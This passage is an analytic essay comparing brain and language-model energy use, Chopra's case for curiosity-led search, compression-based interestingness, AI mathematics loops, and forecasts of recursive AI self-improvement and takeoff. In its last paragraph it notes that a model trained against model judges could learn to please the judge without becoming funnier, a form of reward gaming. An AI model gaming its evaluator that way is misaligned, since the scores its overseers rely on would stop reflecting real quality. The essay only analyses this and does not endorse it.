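A cell that fires in half of all slots conveys 1 bit per slot using half a spike on average, or 2 bits per spike. A cell that fires in 1 percent of slots conveys only 0.081 bits per slot, but about 8 bits per spike. Real neurons fall short of these figures because their signals are noisy and partly redundant, but they show the same trend. Sterling and Laughlin's chapter includes measurements from guinea pig retinas in which bits per spike fell as the firing rate rose. Faster firing also needs thicker fibres, and doubling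 the rate takes about four times the volume and energy supply.

However, it takes about 12 of the quiet cells to convey as much as one busy cell. Together they use a quarter of the spikes, but all 12 use energy even at rest. *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches* accounts for this by dividing information by the total energy used for resting and spiking. Suppose that resting for one slot takes a tenth as much energy as a spike. Then the cell that fires half the time conveys 1.7 bits per unit of energy, and the one that fires 1 percent of the time conveys only 0.7. The best rate is about 15 percent, at 2.4 bits. Very sparse firing is efficient only if resting takes little energy, but Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that keeping cells ready to fire takes at least half of the brain's energy.

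The explainer's example of sparse firing contains an arithmetic error. It compares 1,000 neurons that each fire 10 times a second with 10 that fire 100 times a second while the other 990 stay silent, and claims that the average rate is the same. The first arrangement produces 10,000 spikes a second, or 10 per neuron, and the second produces 1,000, or 1 per neuron. To keep the average at 10, 100 neurons would have to fire at the higher rate. The explainer also leaves out an advantage of the second arrangement, that the choice of active neurons can carry information. Choosing 10 neurons out of 1,000 can encode about 78 bits.

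The explainer also gives the number of neurons in the cortex as 86 billion, but that is the count for the whole brain, and the cortex has fewer than 20 billion. It gives their average firing rate as well under once a second, while Quanta Magazine gives four times a second for neurons in general. Both rates are far below the roughly 250 times a second that would convey the most information per second if energy were unlimited.

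Long connections also use a lot of energy. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert estimate that the human cortex spends about 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on long-distance communication. It therefore makes sense for cells that exchange signals to be close together. For example, neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex, and most connections in the cortex are short. Computer chips have a similar problem. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

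Another way to save wire is to compute more inside each cell. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, can do more than add those inputs up. In the retina, a starburst cell has branches that respond most strongly to light moving outward from the cell's centre. Such light reaches the inner part of a branch first. The signal from there takes time to travel, so it arrives at the tip just as the light does, and the two inputs add up. Light moving inward excites the tip first, so the signals arrive there separately. (The explainer mistakenly has outward-moving light reaching the far end first.) By the explainer's estimate, the same job would take around a dozen simpler neurons.

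### Twenty watts against seven hundred

The explainer contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the 700 watts of an Nvidia H100, a chip used to train and run language models. Newer chips draw more, and *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) describes tests on one with a limit of 1,300 watts. But watts measure energy per second, so the comparison means little unless we also know how much work the brain and the chip each do in that second. The explainer partly acknowledges this when it recommends breaking down energy use by task.

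Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, does so for language. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Language models running on an H100 or a newer chip used less than that. They manage it by batching, which means serving many users at once. A chip spends much of its energy moving the model's weights out of memory, and one trip can serve the whole batch. For a batch of b requests,

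energy per token ≈ m + k/b

where k is the cost of moving the weights and m is the cost of computing each token. A brain keeps its memory in the same place as its processing and is efficient with a batch of one.

More recent measurements also suggest that a language model uses less energy than a brain to produce the same amount of text. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that an average chat reply of 717 tokens took 184 joules on Nvidia's B200 chip, as much as a brain uses in 9 seconds. At two tokens per word, a person would need nearly two minutes to say the reply aloud, and their brain would use about 2,150 joules in that time. Counting the rest of the data centre might double the model's figure, but it would still be far below the brain's.

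However, the brain would have used most of that energy anyway. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues concluded that demanding mental tasks raise the brain's energy consumption by only 5 percent over rest, according to Quanta Magazine. That is about 1 watt, or 108 joules for the same reply, and at that figure the brain becomes the more efficient of the two. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full 20 watts because a brain can't switch off its upkeep. That is reasonable for measuring the energy needed to have a brain at all, but the smaller figure measures the extra energy used for a task.

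The results for models vary even more, so a ratio between the energy use of brains and language models is useful only alongside the set-up behind it. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured 313,000 joules for an average problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, when the model reasoned at length. A brain would take more than four hours to use that much energy, while contestants get 12 minutes per problem. The model used roughly 25 times as much GPU energy per token as the average for reasoning tasks in Chung and colleagues' study.

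The brain's advantage is much clearer in learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human body running at 100 watts uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to the explainer, training a frontier model takes gigawatt-hours. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, also find a difference of orders of magnitude over a lifetime. The gap per user is narrower, because one trained model can serve millions of people, while every child has to learn from scratch. But a child keeps learning with little extra energy, whereas developers have to train a model further whenever they want to change its weights.

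## Curiosity, open-ended search and accumulated learning

Children learn many things that nobody set as a target, but developers have to decide what to train a model on. Chopra has written mostly about how people, rather than developers of models, choose what to aim for. *Getting things done by not trying*, on Inverted Passion, contains his notes on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. In his summary, a goal helps only when it is "one hop away", meaning the person already knows how to reach it. An author with a publishing contract, for example, can usefully set a deadline for a first draft. Someone who wants to build the next Google doesn't know how to get there, and the obvious first steps, such as a market survey, are the ones everybody else is taking.

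According to the book, the steps that lead to a breakthrough are recognisable only afterwards. Chopra's example is the vacuum tube, which engineers developed for radio and later used in digital computers. Computers didn't strictly need tubes, however. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and Konrad Zuse built a working computer from relays in 1941. Babbage still supports the book's argument, because he had a clear goal but lived too early to achieve it. But the engineers who built the electronic machines of the 1940s were also trying to build computers, and pursuing that goal worked once the parts existed.

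For anything further away, Chopra recommends following whatever seems most interesting. He thinks this keeps people away from obvious ideas that don't work, gives them an unusual combination of tastes, and removes the pressure to succeed.

### The maze

Lehman and Stanley had better evidence than anecdotes. In experiments first published in 2008, they evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze. The usual method breeds each generation from the robots that finish closest to the exit. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, this rewards robots for getting stuck. Novelty search, their alternative, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new:

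novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, including archived earlier ones. A robot that stops in a dead end where many others have stopped scores close to zero, even if the exit is just behind the wall.

In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit, while the usual method did so in only 3. Both methods solved the easier maze in every run, but novelty search was about three times as fast.

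That result shows that a sensible-looking goal can be worse than no goal, but it is weaker evidence about finding valuable things in general. A maze is small and walled, so a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep being novel by wandering off, and novelty search usually failed. They had also decided in advance that a robot's final position was what had to be new, and nobody makes that choice for a scientist or a founder.

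### Survivors and the Moon landing

Chopra's own evidence comes from famous successes, including the founders of Google, J. K. Rowling and Steve Jobs. Jobs took a calligraphy class with no practical purpose and drew on it ten years later for the Macintosh. These examples leave out curious people who failed, because people rarely write books about them. If 90 of 100 celebrated founders had followed their interests, but so had 90 percent of failed founders, then following one's interests would have made no difference to success.

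Chopra concedes part of this, saying that most of what people find interesting doesn't amount to much and that luck always plays a huge part. He also grants that NASA set out to land people on the Moon and did it, but calls such cases exceptions, with a thousand failures for every ambitious project that went well. His argument depends on comparing this with the failure rate for curious explorers, which he doesn't give. He still promises that an explorer will eventually find something worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with his concession that most interests lead to little.

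The Moon landing is a bigger problem for the rule than he allows. When President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, it was many hops away, since no American had yet orbited the Earth. If the goal was acceptable because NASA could divide it into short hops, such as reaching orbit and docking two spacecraft, then other ambitious goals can be divided too, and the rule excludes very little. A more defensible version would be that a distant goal is useful when there is a trustworthy way to tell whether one is getting closer, which NASA had and the robots in the maze didn't.

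Chopra's last argument is that a curious person will at least have had fun. That's a good reason to be curious, but it isn't evidence about how discoveries happen.

### Curiosity as a research method

In Lossfunk's *Manifesto for doing good science in AI*, Chopra repeats that greatness "can only be stumbled upon" and makes curiosity the first step of research. A researcher picks a domain out of curiosity, reads until new papers contain almost nothing new, and asks what everyone is missing. The later steps are much stricter. The researcher states a precise claim, isolates the part of the system it concerns, tests it in various contexts, and writes the paper last. Researchers should also match their evidence to the scope of the claim and treat a good result as a probable bug until friends have looked for one and failed to find it.

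So curiosity selects the question and ordinary discipline guides the work after that, which is a sensible division. Each experiment is a goal one step away. But Chopra also wants researchers to ask whether a finding will be "impactful or merely novel", and nobody can answer that reliably in advance if the important stepping stones are recognisable only in hindsight. A LessWrong reader raised a different problem, asking how Chopra would make sure the impact was good.

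His historical example is also oversimplified. He says Darwin waited 20 years to publish because he wanted enough evidence. Darwin did collect evidence for all that time, but he published after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858.

In *Notes on doing science and research* on his blog, Inverted Passion, Chopra lists the manifesto among four posts in which he was trying to work out what research is. The manifesto is best read as a founder's working rules.

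### What makes something interesting

Chopra's advice depends on the word "interesting", which he never defines in his notes on the book. He uses it alongside "fun", "novel" and "fascinating". The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has been trying to define interestingness for machines since about 1990, and his definition is based on compression. Chopra calls the brain a compression machine, but he doesn't define "interesting" that way in these notes.

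In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish several ideas that everyday speech often confuses. Something is novel if the learner has rarely or never met it, and surprising if the learner's model gave it a low probability. Neither is enough to make something interesting, because of what they call the noisy TV problem. A machine that seeks out whatever it predicts worst will watch random static forever, since every frame is new and unpredictable.

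Schmidhuber's proposal is to measure progress in compression. A thing is interesting to the extent that studying it reduces the combined length, in bits, of the learner's model and the data described with its help, the same total that Queloz and Beckmann use when λ is 1. These invented figures show the difference:

| What the learner studies | New? | Bits before | Bits after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
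| A record of 1,000 coin flips | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A page the learner knows by heart | No | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 binary digits that look random but follow a short rule | Yes | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

Memorising the coin flips doesn't help, because it only moves the 1,000 bits from the data into the model. The best discoveries also shorten the description of things the learner already knew. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, covered both falling objects and the orbits of planets.

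However, this measures interest only after the learner has done the work, and the learner has to choose what to explore beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. In their mathematical analysis, expected future progress depends on how recent the last breakthrough was, but the strength of the link varies greatly with the assumptions about what kinds of object the learner is likely to meet. Chopra's advice to follow the gradient of interestingness is therefore a reasonable bet only in some environments.

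The definition also fits people imperfectly. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, objects that some things that don't interest humans would count as interesting under it. He adds that people often prefer rewards arranged so that they don't get their fill too early, even when something else would teach them more.

### Learning flywheels

In Inverted Passion's *Learning flywheels are all you need*, Chopra argues that accumulated learning matters more than individual ability. People 100,000 years ago had the same cognitive capacity as people today, he says, yet modern technology and knowledge emerged only in the last thousand years or so. He credits learning flywheels such as writing, books, schools and the scientific method, which let each generation build on the previous one. He expects flywheels to matter most for AI too, once models pass a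 threshold of ability that he thinks even open models have reached. He predicts that little will happen for a while, and then everything will change at once.

The history is roughly right, and it fits Dennett's account of culture spreading discoveries faster than genes can. Its best support is that societies with the same biology have differed enormously in technology. But the timing is imprecise, because farming is more than 10,000 years old and writing about 5,000, and skulls can't show that people 100,000 years ago could think as well as people today. Population growth is a rival explanation. The world had roughly 300 million people a thousand years ago and has more than 8 billion now, so even without better institutions there would be over 25 times as many people to have ideas. The flywheels and the population helped each other grow.

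Chopra doesn't explain how to tell where the threshold is. Some threshold seems likely, since chimpanzees pass on simple tool use but have never developed writing. One could test for a threshold in models by running several of different ability through the same loop with the same computing power. If there is one, the weaker models should stall early while the stronger ones keep improving.

### From school mathematics to open problems

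Chopra's most concrete forecast is that a model that does OK at high school mathematics can eventually do graduate mathematics if someone puts it in a loop. The loop is repeated rounds of training on problems with checkable answers.

AI has already gone well past graduate level. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, which the proof-checking program Lean accepted, and it later improved the result twice. Chopra mentions on Inverted Passion that an AI helped refute what he calls "Jacob's conjecture", presumably the Jacobian conjecture about when a set of polynomials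 can be reversed.

So he was right about the outcome, but these results don't show that the loop caused it. Newer models have been through more rounds of training on checked answers, but they have also used more computing power, both in training and while working on a problem. Suppose a model solves 20 problems out of 100, then 50 after ten rounds in a loop that used ten times the computing power. The fair comparison is with the original model given the same extra power, perhaps spent on more attempts at each problem. If it solves 45, the loop itself added only 5.

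The broader trends have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures, including an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This seems to support the loop, since developers train reasoning models on checked answers, but those models typically also do much more computation per answer. *METR Time Horizons* finds that the length of task models can complete had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year and then began growing much faster. The post predicts a return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning, the training behind such loops, makes up a sizable share of compute spending. If so, part of the recent speed came from raising that spending from a low base.

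People are also still an important part of the loop, since Physical Superintelligence's staff chose the related problems that the system worked on next. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard choosing what to work on as the unsolved half of self-improvement, because a model trained naively on its own output gets worse, and no one has a general method for choosing new material that will keep it learning.

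### Which domains come next

In Inverted Passion's *What domains will be the last ones to get automated from AI?*, Chopra expects such loops to succeed first where it is easy to build a verifier, which checks whether the work is right, where few outside factors affect the result, and where automating the work is worth a lot of money. Coding does well on all three. By contrast, a startup's success depends on many random factors, and handling laboratory equipment is hard to verify.

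This checklist is useful, but its conditions are less independent than Chopra's word "orthogonal" suggests. Outside factors are one of the main reasons a verifier is hard to build, since a startup can fail after a series of good decisions. Money also helps pay for verifiers. Pure mathematics doesn't fit the checklist well, because hardly anyone buys theorems, yet AI reached its open problems early. Perhaps companies value the prestige, or the condition about money matters less where checking costs almost nothing.

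### Recursive self-improvement

The loop with the largest possible consequences is AI improving AI. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, Chopra, posting as invertedpassion (2026), argues that a crude form of this is already happening and will become more sophisticated. He expects any resulting superintelligence to be jagged, meaning much better at some things than at others.

He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from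 AI. On that estimate, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, or 40 percent of the new pace.

This comes much closer than the mathematics results to separating the loop's effect from that of computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, although compute was growing all along and presumably still drives some of the remaining progress. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chopra fairly warns readers about the redactions and about Anthropic's interest in showing acceleration when it was about to go public.

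His explanation of the speed-up centres on simulated workplaces. A data company hires an expert in, say, cross-border leveraged buyouts to design a task, its documents and the criteria for success. AI labs buy thousands of these environments and train agents in them. Chopra puts this industry at $10 billion and says that AI agents are starting to speed up every part of the process, including the interviews with experts. This process is nearly the opposite of following what is interesting, because each environment sets an explicit, nearby goal and what customers will pay for determines which goals come next.

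How suddenly all this could change the world depends partly on how long each turn of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per turn falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each turn doubles a system's ability. If the turns take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. If turn n instead takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on), the total time has no limit, so growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. And if no turn can take less than a month, because someone has to train a model or run an experiment, growth eventually settles into doubling every month, which is still extremely fast.

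Forecasters disagree about AI self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argued in March that it is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. After METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement is not here yet and is not inevitable.

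In another post on Inverted Passion, Chopra wonders why small local businesses haven't become visibly more efficient now that everyone has a consultant with all the world's knowledge in their pocket. He thinks inertia is part of the reason, but that perhaps advice was never the bottleneck. The same may be true of knowledge in general. If so, a flywheel that produces knowledge faster would change daily life less suddenly than he predicts.

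### Jokes, where nobody can check the answer

Chopra's joke study, in which 62 people rated jokes by six models, was partly meant to test whether progress in mathematics and coding carries over to tasks without a verifier. He thinks a good joke links an odd situation to something familiar. According to Looks, Schmidhuber has claimed that the drive for compression progress also helps explain jokes.

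The raters saw pairs of jokes that two different models had written from the same words. They found GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.5 funnier as a group than GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5. GPT-6 Astra's jokes got at least a chuckle more than half the time.

The rank correlation of 0.714 between release date and funniness comes from the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank by date and its rank by funniness. With six models, 0.714 means that the squared differences add up to 10. Of the 720 possible orderings, 49 do at least as well. Counting equally strong correlations in the opposite direction, as a standard test does, gives p ≈ 0.14, so this could easily be chance.

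Size is another possible explanation. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini are small models, and Opus 4.5 beat the slightly newer GPT-5.2. Leaving out the people who quit partway probably inflated the scores, but it didn't necessarily change the models' order.

Other evidence is just as informal. *LaughBench* found that no model produced real laughter, though the best ones occasionally drew a smile. But Axios' *AI asks* (2025) cites a study in which nearly 70 percent of participants rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than human ones. The results may differ because beating an average person's joke is much easier than making someone laugh.

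Chopra also asked language models to judge the jokes, and their ranking of the six models largely agreed with the human one. He wonders whether AI labs already train models to be funny by using other models as judges. Such judges would be a weak verifier, because his human raters often disagreed about which particular jokes were better. A model trained this way could learn to score well with the judge without becoming funnier to people.
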